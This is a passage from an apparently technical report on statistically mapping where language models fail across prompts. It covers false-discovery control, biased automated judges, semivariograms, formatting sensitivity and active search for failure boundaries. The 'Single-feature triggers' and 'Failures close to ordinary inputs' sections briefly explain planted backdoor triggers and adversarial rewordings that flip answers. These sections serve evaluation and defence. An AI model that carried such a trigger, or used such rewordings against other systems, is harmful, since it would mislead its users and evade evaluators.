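A map has many links, and testing each one adds another chance of a false alarm. *A comparative analysis of aspatial statistics for detecting racial disparities* gives the example of testing ten counties at the 5% level. Even if no county has a real disparity, there is a 40% chance that at least one test will be significant.

The traditional remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. This limits the chance of even one false alarm, but it misses many real effects. The alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported boundaries that are false. The Bayesian version is simple:

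1. For each link, calculate the probability v that it is a boundary.
2. Sort the links from the highest v to the lowest.
3. Go down the list, keeping a running average of 1 − v, the probability that a link is not a boundary.
4. Stop before this average exceeds the chosen limit.

| Link | Probability of a boundary | Running average of 1 − v |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 1.0% |
| B | 0.97 | 2.0% |
| C | 0.95 | 3.0% |
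| D | 0.90 | 4.8% |
| E | 0.80 | 7.8% |
| F | 0.60 | 13.2% |

With a limit of 5%, the evaluator reports A to D. With a limit of 10%, it also reports E, which has a 20% chance of being false. The limit applies to the list as a whole, so the last entries can be much less certain.

Some published versions of this rule contain a mistake. Aiello and Banerjee, and Li, Banerjee and colleagues (2015) in *Bayesian Models for Detecting Difference Boundaries in Areal Data*, define the cut-off for v as the highest value that meets the limit, which would leave almost nothing on the list. The cut-off should be the lowest such value, as Wu and Banerjee define it.

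### Results on simulated maps

These papers report sensitivity (the share of true boundaries a method flags) and specificity (the share of other borders it does not flag). Both depend on how many borders the method flags, so the table also shows the sensitivity of flagging the same number at random.

| Simulation | Borders flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sensitivity of random flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
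| Li and colleagues, Minnesota | 50 of 211 | 93% | 96% | 24% |
| Wu and Banerjee, US counties | 4,540 of 9,119 | 71% | 86% | 50% |
| Aiello and Banerjee, California, disease 1 | 110 of 139 | 80% | 24% | 79% |
| Aiello and Banerjee, California, disease 2 | 110 of 139 | 92% | 40% | 79% |

Li and colleagues divided Minnesota into a few regions with very different rates, which made the boundaries easy to find. Even the older method of Lu and Carlin, which ranks borders by the estimated difference in risk, had a sensitivity of 86%. Aiello and Banerjee's sensitivity of 80% for disease 1 is no better than chance, and their results for two of the other three diseases are similar. They attribute the modest sensitivity to their model's extra uncertainty about which areas are neighbours.

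Wu and Banerjee set a limit of 10%, and 10.2% of the boundaries they reported were false. (They write that the map had 4,562 true boundaries, but their percentages only fit about 5,700.) The rule worked here, but they had generated the data from the same kind of model that they fitted. With the wrong model, the probabilities can be wrong, and the running average will be too. A stricter limit also finds fewer of the true boundaries. When they lowered it to 5% in a version of the model that also estimated the spatial share of the variance, sensitivity fell from about 70% to about 50%.

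The share of borders flagged in real data varies widely. With a limit of 5%, Wu and Banerjee flagged 731 of 8,793 county borders across the United States for lung cancer deaths. At the same limit, Aiello and Banerjee flagged 126 of California's 139 county borders for new cases of lung cancer. A list that contains nine-tenths of all borders does little to show where risk changes most. An evaluator who gets such a list should raise the minimum difference rather than tighten the limit.

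### An example with 28,470 links

Suppose an evaluator has 5,694 prompts, as many as in Broadwater and Broadwater's benchmark, and links each one to ten mutual neighbours. Each link joins two prompts, so there are 5,694 × 10 / 2 = 28,470 links. The evaluator runs each prompt five times and finds two neighbours, one that never failed and one that failed all five times.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if both prompts have the same failure rate. There are 252 ways to choose which five of the ten runs fail, and only two of them put all the failures on one prompt. The p-value is therefore 2/252, or 0.0079. That would be convincing for one pair chosen in advance, but no result from five runs per prompt can fall below the Bonferroni threshold for 28,470 links, which is 0.05/28,470, or about 1.8 in a million.

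With n runs per prompt, the smallest possible p-value is 2 divided by the number of ways to choose n runs out of 2n. It first falls below the threshold at n = 12, which takes 68,328 generations for the whole benchmark. With 12 runs, a pair of prompts passes only if one prompt fails every run and the other fails none. If the true failure rates are 2% and 90%, the chance of that is 22%. With 20 runs per prompt, it rises to about 93%. A jump from 20% to 60% would need roughly 70 runs per prompt for a 50% chance of passing.

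False discovery control needs fewer runs if the map has many boundary links. The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is at most 0.05 × (its rank) / 28,470. It reports the link with that p-value and all links earlier in the order. The table shows how many links must have perfect separation for the procedure to report them, if no other links have small p-values.

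| Runs per prompt | Smallest possible p-value | Links that must have it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0079 | 4,520 |
| 6 | 0.0022 | 1,233 |
| 8 | 0.00016 | 89 |
| 10 | 0.000011 | 7 |
| 12 | 0.0000007 | 1 |

A failure region of 30 prompts, each with three neighbours outside it, has 90 links across its edge. Eight runs per prompt would be just enough to report them all, a third fewer than Bonferroni requires. Five runs would be too few unless about 16% of all links had perfect separation.

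The links are not independent, however, because each shares a prompt with 18 others. One prompt with an unlucky set of runs can therefore produce ten small p-values at once. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee covers independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence. Another correction covers any kind of dependence, but it would divide the 5% limit by about 10.8 here.

Nguyen and Fithian (2025), in *Controlling the false discovery rate under a non-parametric graphical dependence model*, offer a less conservative alternative that uses a list of which tests may depend on each other. It gives the same results as Benjamini–Hochberg when no two reported tests are listed as possibly dependent. However, many of the links reported at the edge of a failure region share prompts, so the method could lose power there. Nguyen and Fithian note that uncorrected Benjamini–Hochberg usually controls false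 discoveries in realistic simulations, although there is often no proof that it must.

In a Bayesian model, whether a detected boundary is judged real depends heavily on the prior probability of a boundary. Suppose that two neighbours either share one failure rate or have two unrelated ones, and that every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Observing 0 failures out of 5 in one neighbour and 5 out of 5 in the other is then 77 times as likely if the rates are unrelated.

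| Prior share of links with unrelated rates | Probability after seeing 0 and 5 failures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 90% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 7% |

The evidence would be stronger than this on a map where most prompts rarely fail, because a shared low failure rate almost never produces five failures out of five. The evaluator can estimate the typical failure rate and the proportion of boundary links from the whole map.

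### Pooling along a boundary

Testing links one at a time wastes information if many of them cross the same boundary. *Boundary Discontinuity Designs* (2025) describes two ways to measure the effect of a border, such as one between districts with different policies. The analyst can estimate the effect at each point on the border, or pool observations near the border and estimate one average effect.

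Suppose an evaluator suspects a boundary between ten-digit and eleven-digit numbers, and runs 20 prompts on each side five times each. The true failure rates are 10% and 40%. With only one prompt on each side, the standard error of the difference would be about 26 points, nearly as large as the difference itself. With all 40 prompts, it is about 6 points if the prompts on each side have the same failure rate, and about 8 if their rates vary with a standard deviation of 20 points. Either way, 200 generations are enough to detect the jump.

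Pooling also reduces the number of tests. With 50 candidate boundaries instead of 28,470 links, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.001. *Where Is My Physics Wrong?* (2026) uses the same idea to find where a physical model disagrees with data. It calculates one p-value per region, then applies Benjamini–Hochberg. Its regions do not overlap, which keeps the tests nearly independent. An evaluator could likewise assign each prompt to only one candidate boundary. As with wombling curves, the candidates shouldn't come from the data used to test them, and an average can hide a short stretch of boundary.

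Perets and Mannor (2026), in *Finite Resources False Discovery Rate Control in Structured Hypothesis Spaces*, share information between tests without putting them in fixed groups. They estimate how the probability of a real effect varies across the map, so a test near other promising tests needs less evidence. Applying this to boundaries assumes that real boundaries occur close together. A similar assumption made results much worse in the simulations by Rushworth and colleagues.

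Perets and Mannor also propose a safer rule that uses the map only to choose a shortlist of tests, then ranks those tests without it. They state that this controls false discoveries however wrong the map is. That can't be true in every case, because if the shortlist contained only links without a jump, every reported boundary would be false.

### Boundaries made by the judge

All these calculations assume that the recorded failures are correct. Usually an automated judge, often another language model, decides whether a response is a failure. If the judge treats two phrasings differently, the map will show a boundary caused by the judge rather than the model under test. For example, a crude safety judge might flag any response containing the word "kill". The map would then show a boundary between "How do I stop a Python process?" and "How do I kill a Python process?", even if the model answers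 both equally well.

The measured failure rate is

p × s + (1 − p) × f

where p is the true failure rate, s is the share of real failures that the judge catches, and f is the share of good responses that it wrongly marks as failures. In this invented example, the only difference between the phrasings is in f.

| | Phrasing A | Phrasing B |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate (p) | 10% | 10% |
| Real failures caught (s) | 90% | 90% |
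| Good responses marked as failures (f) | 2% | 40% |
| Measured failure rate | 10.8% | 45% |
| Agreement with a perfect human labeller | 97% | 63% |

The judge has created a jump of 34 points. More runs will only make the evaluator more confident in it, and false discovery control won't remove it, because the measured rates do differ. The judge's average agreement with the human is 80%, the same as for Broadwater and Broadwater's judge, so an overall agreement rate can't rule out a large false boundary.

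### Checks before reporting a boundary

As with clusters and wombling curves, the best protection against lucky results is to test a boundary on new runs, not the runs used to find it. This can also take much less compute than running the whole benchmark many times.

Suppose the evaluator runs all 5,694 prompts five times and shortlists the 60 links whose failure counts differ by at least four. Rerunning the prompts in those links (at most 120) 20 times each brings the total to at most 30,870 generations, less than half of the 68,328 needed to run every prompt 12 times. A link whose prompts have true failure rates of 2% and 90% has an 88% chance of making the shortlist and is then almost certain to pass a Bonferroni test for 60 links. With 12 runs of every prompt, its chance of passing was 22%.

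The same judge will make the same mistakes on fresh responses, so the evaluator should also have a second judge score them, preferably one built on a different model. If the jump disappears, at least one of the judges is wrong, but if it remains, the judges may still share a bias. When the judge sees the prompt as well as the response, the evaluator can also show it the same response with each of the two phrasings of the prompt, provided they ask for the same thing. Any consistent change in the verdict must then come from the judge.

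Human labels can show whether a boundary is real, but the evaluator needs them from both sides of it. The labellers should see the responses in random order and, where possible, without the original phrasing. In the example above, 50 random responses from each side would contain about five real failures each. The standard error of the difference would be about 6 points, so the labels would be enough to rule out a jump of 34 points but not one of 10.

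In principle, labels also allow a correction, since p = (measured rate − f) / (s − f). For phrasing B, this gives (0.45 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40), or 10%. But if the evaluator estimated f as 33% instead of 40%, the corrected rate would be 21%, so fixing the judge and rescoring the saved responses is usually better.

A permutation test checks whether chance could explain a pooled difference. For ten questions, each written in two phrasings, the evaluator swaps the two sets of results within randomly chosen questions and recalculates the average difference. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, arrangements. If all ten questions fail more often under phrasing B, only the real arrangement and the one with every question swapped have an average difference that large in either direction, so the p-value is 2/1,024, or about 0.002. Each prompt's runs have to stay together, because five runs of one prompt are not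 evidence about five different prompts.

To estimate how many false boundaries a method reports, the evaluator can fit a smooth surface, simulate new pass-or-fail results from it, and run the whole boundary search on those. If the search reports 40 boundaries on the real map and about 30 on each simulated one, most of the 40 are probably false. Shuffling prompts across the whole map would be a poor test because it places unlike prompts side by side, so the shuffled maps would usually have more large jumps than the real one.

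## Where learned systems break the assumption of a smooth surface

Every method that shares information between prompts assumes that nearby prompts tend to have similar failure rates. Boundary-aware priors allow exceptions, but they still require most linked cells to be similar. A semivariogram, which plots half the average squared difference between scores against the distance between prompts, can test whether this assumption holds for a language model.

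Two prompts with accuracies of 80% and 74%, for example, contribute 0.06²/2, or 0.0018, to the average at their distance. On a smooth surface, the average is small for close pairs and grows with distance until it levels off. A common formula for the curve is

γ(d) = c₀ + c₁(1 − e^(−d/a))

The nugget, c₀, is the height of the curve just above a distance of zero. It includes measurement noise and any real variation over distances shorter than the gap between the closest prompts. The sill, c₀ + c₁, is the height at which the curve levels off, and it corresponds to the overall variance of the scores. The range, a, sets how quickly the curve reaches the sill.

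### How smooth the measured surfaces are

*SAGE* fitted this curve to the accuracy of system prompts on three tasks. The typical variation in the table is the square root of the sill.

| Task | Prompts | Range | Typical variation in accuracy (points) | Correlation at distance 0.1 | Correlation at distance 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula (writing financial formulas as code) | 85 | 0.174 | 5.9 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
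| AppWorld (agent tasks in everyday apps) | 58 | 0.180 | 7.2 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| FiNER (labelling financial terms) | 96 | 0.663 | 4.4 | 0.86 | 0.64 |

The paper describes the range as the distance at which accuracies become effectively uncorrelated, but by its own formula the correlation there is still 0.37. It falls to 0.05 at about three times the range. For FiNER, that is a cosine distance of 1.99, and the maximum is 2. The fitted FiNER curve therefore barely levels off, so its sill and range are extrapolations. Accuracy clearly varies more smoothly on FiNER than on the other two tasks, but the fitted range of 0.663 is uncertain.

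The correlations also leave out the nugget, which the paper doesn't report. If the nugget made up half the sill on Formula, the correlation between measured accuracies at a distance of 0.1 would be 0.28 instead of 0.56. The nugget is the most important of the three numbers for finding boundaries because it includes abrupt changes between very close prompts, but it also includes noise. AppWorld has only 90 training tasks, and at an accuracy of 75%, random variation between runs could account for up to 40% of its sill.

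These results provide little evidence about failure regions, for two reasons. First, each score is an average over a whole dataset. If an instruction makes the model fail every question of a type that makes up 1% of the dataset, the average falls by at most one percentage point. Second, the prompts came from an optimiser, and the data include only those that reached its pool of top performers. If a small edit made accuracy collapse, the optimiser would usually have discarded the edited prompt, so the collapse would be missing from the data.

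Even with ideal data, a semivariogram can't distinguish gradual changes from sudden jumps. If accuracy along a line through the map switches between two levels at random places, its semivariogram has exactly the exponential shape in the formula above. A Gaussian process with a continuous surface can have a semivariogram of the same shape. Without a nugget, the fitted curve for Formula would match a continuous surface just as well as one that jumps by 12 points about once every 0.35 units of distance.

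The way prompts are chosen also affects how smooth the surface looks. Hintze (2025), in *Characterizing Fitness Landscape Structures in Prompt Engineering*, asked Llama 3.2 to find errors in statements, using two sets of system prompts. One set had 1,024 prompts, made by filling a template with every combination of ten error types, and the other had 1,000 prompts from a search that favoured variety. In the template set, the correlation between prompts' accuracies declined steadily with the distance between them. In the varied set, the correlation was low for the closest prompts and highest at a cosine distance of about 0.3, so a nearest-neighbour graph would link prompts to some of their least informative neighbours.

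Both patterns may be weaker than they look. Nearly all the template prompts scored around 50%, and the correlation between them stayed below 0.2 even at the shortest distances. The varied set probably had few close pairs because the search kept its prompts apart, so its low correlation may be partly noise.

Hintze also simulated someone improving a prompt in small steps. In the template set, steps of up to 0.063 raised the best accuracy from 0.458 to 0.61. In the varied set, accuracy stayed near 0.086 until the steps reached 0.4 to 0.5. Hintze takes this as confirmation that the varied set's surface is rugged. But no two prompts in that set were closer than 0.102, and each simulated search ended when no prompt was within reach, so steps shorter than that would have failed on any surface.

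### Text has no arbitrarily small steps

Wombling has no exact counterpart for text because edits can't be arbitrarily small, and even a tiny edit may change the task completely. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) discusses a puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central point and the model has to list the path to a named target. Changing the one token (a word or piece of a word) that names the target changes the whole correct answer. The paper treats sensitivity to single tokens as the text counterpart of smoothness, and by that standard this task isn't smooth.

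An edit that a reader wouldn't notice can also change a model's output. In *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), adding up to two spaces at the start or end of a prompt led to very different documents, with all settings unchanged. A space can change how the software splits the text into tokens, so the model receives a different input. The effect on accuracy may still be modest. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared two ways of tokenizing the space before an answer letter, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 61.5% on MMLU with one and 63.9% with the other.

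Without small steps, an evaluator has to decide what counts as a neighbourhood. Wan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Magic Words*, use all prompts within a chosen distance, which can be an edit distance, a distance between embeddings, or membership of a family of rewordings. They then measure a prompt by the worst loss in its neighbourhood:

L_S(p, ρ) = max L(p′), over all p′ within distance ρ of p

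The worst result among a prompt's rewordings can replace the slope, which isn't defined for text. In practice, the software tries only a sample of rewordings, and the worst of 100 will usually be worse than the worst of 10, so two prompts' values are comparable only if the evaluator used the same number of rewordings for both.

### Greedy answers and sampled answers

A model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and under greedy decoding it always picks the token with the highest logit. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) define the margin of a multiple-choice answer as the correct option's logit minus the highest logit among the other options. A greedy answer is correct as long as this margin is above zero, however small.

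Suppose only two options are plausible and a rewording lowers the margin from 0.2 to −0.2. If the model samples its answer at temperature T, its failure rate at margin m is 1/(1 + e^(m/T)).

| Temperature | Failure rate before rewording | Failure rate after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 88% |
| 0 (greedy) | 0% | 100% |

The same small change in the model's scores produces a slight rise in failures at a temperature of 1 but a sharp jump at 0. An evaluator who reports a boundary should therefore also report the temperature.

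The failure rate under random sampling is the total probability of all responses that count as failures, so it varies continuously with the model's output probabilities. If the same responses count as failures for two prompts, their failure rates can differ by at most half the sum of the absolute differences between the two prompts' probabilities for each possible response. A greedy output either passes or fails, so even a small change in the probabilities can flip the result.

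Sampling only removes the sudden jumps in failure rate that come from always picking the top answer. The output probabilities themselves can still change greatly between two similar prompts, and then the failure rate can too, so the map may not be smooth.

Pass/fail scoring can make a change in failure rate steeper, even when outputs are sampled. If a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins the answer, a model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time fails about 10% of tasks. At 99% per step, it fails 63%. A drop of 0.9 points in per-step reliability therefore raises the failure rate by more than 50 points.

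Averaging over a dataset can hide sharp changes on individual questions. Suppose a new instruction lowers every question's margin by 0.1, and 3% of the questions had margins between 0 and 0.1. Those questions flip from always right to always wrong, but average accuracy falls by only 3 percentage points. The smooth surface of averages that *SAGE* measured for FiNER can therefore coexist with sharp drops on individual questions.

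### When formatting changes the result

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* reports an extreme case in which accuracy differed by 76 points between equivalent prompt formats for LLaMA-2-13B. Across 53 tasks and several models, the median gap between the best and worst of ten random formats was 7.5 points. Formats that suited one model often didn't suit another. This weakens the earlier idea of using results from related models as extra maps, which assumes that the models share boundaries.

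Some sharp drops in measured performance between formats come from the software that extracts the answers. In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) gave four models the same questions in five formats and collected 140,000 responses. If the software couldn't extract an answer, the response counted as wrong. The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst formats, averaged over seven tasks.

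| Model | Gap in accuracy (points) | Gap in share of readable answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

One format required JSON without Markdown, but Phi-4 began 85.3% of its responses with a Markdown code marker. The software could read only 2.8% of its answers in that format, and 0.7% counted as correct. Mehta cut off every response at 24 tokens, which left little room for a code marker or for the reasoning that another format required. A higher limit might have narrowed some of the gaps.

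Whether this cliff matters depends on the use. A program that needs valid JSON will fail on Phi-4's responses. But an evaluator who wants to know whether Phi-4 can answer the questions would be mapping where the answer-reading software fails, not where the model does. More runs won't correct this error, just as they won't correct a biased judge.

Formatting can also change the answer itself. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt. Across 30 characters, accuracy on MMLU varied by 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters was no more robust.

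The choice of separator also affected attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens influence the next one. On a dictionary lookup task, good separators directed more attention to the tokens that held the answer. This suggests that a poor separator can make a model attend to the wrong part of the prompt. Naming the separator in the instructions raised Qwen's MMLU accuracy by 14.2 points.

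GPT-4o had the widest variation, from 78.6% with "@" to 33.0% with "?". Its average over all 30 characters was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, and the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. The surface is fairly flat across most of the characters but drops very sharply for at least one.

All these models are old by late-2026 standards. Mikaelson and colleagues found small effects for most of the newer models they tested. Together with the result for Qwen-2.5-72B, this suggests that large formatting effects are not inevitable.

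### Single-feature triggers

A model can learn a rule that depends on one feature, such as refusing any request that contains "kill". Training rewards any feature that predicts the desired output, and attention can carry information from one token to the output whatever the other tokens are. Someone who controls part of the training data could also plant such a rule, which is then called a backdoor. In either case, the failure rate changes abruptly when the token is added or removed, because a token is either present or absent.

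A single token can control the output of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, even when the input contains many other tokens. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trained small transformers to output the first bit of a string of up to 30 bits and ignore the rest, and the models learned this easily. They also discuss an earlier theoretical result, which shows that in a simplified transformer, a token's influence on the output at other positions shrinks in proportion to the prompt's length. Real transformers avoid this limit, partly because they rescale their internal values at each layer.

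Bit strings are much simpler than language, but the example shows how a trigger appears on a map of the input space. Every string has a neighbour that differs in one bit and has the opposite output, so the boundary passes next to every input instead of surrounding a distant region. Similarly, if a trigger is one word in a 200-word prompt, an embedding may place the versions with and without it very close together.

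### Failures close to ordinary inputs

Adversarial inputs are inputs deliberately chosen to make a model fail, and they often lie very close to inputs that the model handles well. This is partly because model inputs have many dimensions. Suppose a score depends equally on 1,024 numbers, and each can change by the same tiny amount. Changes with random signs mostly cancel out, but if an attacker chooses every sign to lower the score, the total effect is typically √1,024, or 32, times as large. A surface can therefore be steep in one direction even if it looks flat in nearly every direction that an evaluator tries at random.

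An attacker can't adjust an embedding's numbers freely, because the embedding has to come from a text, but can try many rewordings. Hu and colleagues tested six existing types of rewrite on multiple-choice questions that Qwen3-32B had answered correctly. The rewrites were not designed to attack this model, but 193 of 2,394 (8%) made it answer incorrectly. If every rewrite had an independent 8% chance of causing an error, someone who tried 20 on one question would succeed at least once 81% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because some questions are much more fragile than others, and a few rewrites may have changed a question's meaning.

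A smooth map showing an average failure rate of 8% would be accurate for users who phrase their questions naturally, but it would badly underestimate the risk from someone who keeps trying until the model fails.

### Evidence for smoother behaviour

There are also reasons to expect few abrupt changes. Hahn and Rofin measure how abruptly a function changes by its sensitivity, which for a string of bits is the number of single-bit flips that change the output. Average sensitivity is the mean over all strings. The table gives the values for strings of 25 bits.

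| Function | Output | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| PARITY | Whether the number of ones is even | 25 |
| MAJORITY | Whether more than half the bits are ones | 4.0 |
| FIRST | The first bit | 1 |

Transformers find PARITY hard to learn, and Hahn and Rofin help explain why by proving that when inputs are long, a transformer that computes a highly sensitive function must have very precisely set weights. Tiny changes to the weights turn it into a different function, usually a much less sensitive one. Such solutions occupy very little of the space of possible weights, and training tends to find solutions that tolerate small changes.

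To test the prediction, researchers trained transformers on random functions of 10 bits, which have 1,024 possible inputs. The transformers saw 128, 256 or 512 of the inputs during training and had to predict the outputs for the rest. The functions they learned were less sensitive than the originals, and the difference was greatest with the fewest training examples. This means a transformer tends to fill the gaps in its training data with something smoother than the true function. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* summarises related research that links lower sensitivity to greater robustness.

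This supports borrowing from neighbours, but low average sensitivity means only that boundaries are rare. The output can still change sharply at them. FIRST has an average sensitivity of only 1, but its output flips completely at its boundary. With MAJORITY on 25 bits, no single flip changes the output for 69% of strings. For the other 31%, where ones and zeros are almost balanced, 13 of the 25 possible flips do. (The paper says that every flip does, but only those that shrink the larger group can.) A function that fails on one of the 33.5 million strings has an average sensitivity of almost zero, although flipping any bit of that string changes the result.

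The theorem also covers only very long inputs and models that produce one output in a single pass. When Hahn and Rofin let a transformer write out intermediate results, its weights no longer had to be so precise, even for PARITY on strings of about 300 bits. Models that write out many reasoning steps may therefore be able to learn much more sensitive functions than the theorem suggests.

Hu and colleagues found a different kind of regularity. They predicted which rewrites would flip a correct answer from three numbers:

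1. The margin on the original question.
2. How far the rewrite moved the model's internal state at one layer.
3. How much the next few layers amplified or reduced that difference.

The prediction achieved an area under the ROC curve of 0.953 for Qwen3-32B and 0.910 for Gemma 4 31B on questions and types of rewrite that were not used to fit it. The layers were chosen using the same set of questions, which may have raised these scores somewhat. Different types of rewrite evidently cause failures in a similar way, by moving the model far enough to use up its margin.

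The evaluator can get the last two numbers only after running the model on the rewrite, and by then can check the answer directly. The margin comes from the original question alone, and for Qwen it scored 0.869 without the other two, so it could be useful in a prompt map. We propose mapping the margin where the evaluator can see the logits, because it shows how close a correct answer is to failing, which a record of passes can't. This would work for multiple-choice questions but not for long free-form answers, which have no single margin.

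Hu and colleagues tried to use slopes to predict when a rewrite would flip the model's answer. They calculated how steeply the margin changed with the model's internal state at a middle layer, then multiplied this slope by the shift that each rewrite caused. The method scored only 0.683 and almost never predicted that the margin would fall below zero, although answers did flip. A local slope was a poor guide to the effect of a real rewording even inside the network, where small steps exist and slopes are well defined.

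The failures also rarely persisted when the answer options were reordered. In a later experiment, Hu and colleagues presented rewritten questions with the options in four different orders. Of the 32 rewrites that caused a failure in at least one order, 28 did so in only one, and none did so in all four. A map made with a fixed option order would show failures in places where a map made with another order would show few or none.

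### Four shapes of failure

These mechanisms can produce at least four shapes on a map, and no spatial method suits all of them.

| Shape | Possible cause | Suitable methods |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | Probabilities that shift gradually under sampling | CAR prior, Gaussian process, wombling |
| Plateau with a cliff | A trigger, or a rule in the answer-reading software | Boundary-aware priors, fused lasso, treed Gaussian process |
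| Thin band | Two answers that are almost tied | Treed or jump Gaussian process with closely spaced tests |
| Scattered points | Interactions that the chosen distance doesn't capture | None that rely on neighbours |

A slope is the easiest shape to recover because smooth priors assume gradual change. Methods that assume a few fixed levels do worse on slopes because they turn them into steps.

When the failure rate is nearly constant on each side of a sharp boundary, removing the links across the boundary still leaves plenty of data to pool on each side. However, the map must include the feature that causes the jump in failure rate, or the jump may look like noise.

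A thin band is a long, narrow strip of failures with successes on both sides. For example, a model that compares two numbers might fail only when they are almost equal. On a grid with one number on each axis, those failures lie along the diagonal. In the earlier smoothing calculation on a large square grid, the value of an isolated failing cell fell from 1 to 0.25. The same calculation gives 0.33 for a diagonal band one cell wide, and 0.45 for a band parallel to an axis. The diagonal band's value falls further because its cells touch only at their corners, so they don't count as neighbours. A boundary-aware prior would have to remove all four links of every cell in the diagonal band, as it would for isolated failures.

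Wombling can miss a band if the smoothing width is too large. Suppose a band is 0.1 wide with a failure rate of 100%, and the method blurs the surface with a standard deviation of 0.2. The peak then falls to about 20%, with gentle slopes on both sides. A jump Gaussian process also has trouble with bands, because it divides each neighbourhood with one boundary and a band has two, so it needs several tests inside the band. The simplest solution may be to map the difference between the two numbers, which turns the band into a plateau of failures at small differences, with an ordinary cliff at its edge.

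No method that estimates a point from its neighbours can predict scattered failures, because the neighbours contain no information about them. Suppose that 2% of prompts always fail, the rest never do, and the failures are unrelated to position on the map. The best estimate for an untested prompt is then 2%, whether its neighbours passed or failed. Testing a thousand more prompts would make the 2% more precise without showing which untested prompts fail. Smoothing would also hide the known failures, and a boundary-aware prior can at best estimate each one from its own results alone.

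A semivariogram can at least show signs of this problem if each prompt has several runs. In this example, the curve would be flat at 0.0196, so the nugget would make up the whole sill. If instead every prompt had a 2% failure rate and 20 runs, noise alone would give a flat curve at about 0.001. A nugget well above the noise expected from the number of runs means that prompts differ over distances too short for the map to show.

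Real failures are probably somewhere between scattered and smooth. In Broadwater and Broadwater's tests, using neighbours roughly doubled the chance of finding a hidden failure but still missed most of them. Failures can also be scattered under one distance measure and grouped under another. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Concept Search* that models tend to fail on combinations of concepts whose internal representations point in similar directions, which distances between texts may not capture. Before giving up on a spatial method, an evaluator could therefore recalculate the semivariogram with other distances, such as one based on surface features or other models' scores. If it is flat for all of them, the evaluator can only find the failures by running the prompts.

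## Choosing further prompts to locate a boundary

An evaluator can write a new prompt that lies between two others, or anywhere else in the input space, and get results within minutes, whereas an epidemiologist can't add a new district between two existing ones. By choosing these prompts well, the evaluator can find a boundary in far fewer runs than it would take to test every prompt heavily.

### Looking for the edge of a region

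Level-set estimation is the task of finding where an unknown function is above a threshold and where it is below. For an evaluator, the function is the failure rate and the threshold is the one that defines a failure region. Bryan, Schneider and colleagues (2005), in *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries*, proposed a simple way to choose the next test. They fit a Gaussian process to the results so far and give each candidate x the score

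straddle(x) = 1.96σ(x) − |μ(x) − λ|

where μ(x) is the estimated failure rate, σ(x) its standard deviation and λ the threshold. The evaluator tests the candidate with the highest score, refits the Gaussian process and repeats. A score is positive only if the candidate's 95% interval contains the threshold, so it is still unclear which side the candidate is on.

With a threshold of 30%, four invented prompts would score as follows, in percentage points:

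| Prompt | Estimated failure rate | Standard deviation | Straddle score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 3 | 5.9 |
| B | 45 | 20 | 24.2 |
| C | 95 | 5 | −55.2 |
| D | 70 | 25 | 9.0 |

The straddle rule chooses B. A search for the worst failures would choose C, which is probably deep inside the region and reveals little about where the region ends. A search for the most uncertain prompt would choose D. A search for the prompt most likely to be on the wrong side of the threshold would choose A, although A's failure rate is already known quite precisely.

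Bryan and colleagues counted how many tests each rule needed to put 99% of points on the correct side of the threshold (95% for the four-dimensional surface).

| Rule | Wavy surface, 2 dimensions | Wavy surface, 4 dimensions | Surface with a jump, 2 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straddle | 106 | 1,265 | 963 |
| Most uncertain | 207 | 2,320 | 4,306 |
| Most likely to be misclassified | Over 10,000 | 6,121 | Over 10,000 |
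| Random | 617 | 6,254 | 7,727 |

The rule that tests the point most likely to be misclassified did badly because it finds one piece of the boundary and keeps testing there. Testing the most uncertain point avoids this but runs many tests at the outer edges of the map. On the surface with a jump, the straddle rule needed about an eighth as many tests as random sampling. A related rule, which multiplies the chance of misclassification by the standard deviation, needed slightly fewer, 740. These tests returned exact values, whereas an evaluator gets noisy ones.

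The straddle rule has also been useful in robotics, where *Learning compositional models of robot skills for task and motion planning* (2020) uses it to learn which settings make a robot's movement succeed.

### Sorting prompts with confidence bounds

The straddle rule has no built-in point at which to stop. Gotovos and colleagues (2013), in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation*, developed an algorithm that stops once it has classified every candidate. It works like this:

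1. Give each prompt the interval Q_t(x) = μ_{t−1}(x) ± √β_t σ_{t−1}(x), where t is the number of the current step and β_t sets the interval's width.
2. Keep only the part that overlaps with all the prompt's earlier intervals. The result, C_t(x), can shrink but never grow.
3. Classify the prompt as above the threshold if min C_t(x) + ε > λ, and below it if max C_t(x) − ε ≤ λ. The tolerance ε is the error that the evaluator will accept.
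4. Among the unclassified prompts, test the one with the greatest ambiguity, min{max C_t(x) − λ, λ − min C_t(x)}.
5. Refit the Gaussian process and repeat until no unclassified prompts remain.

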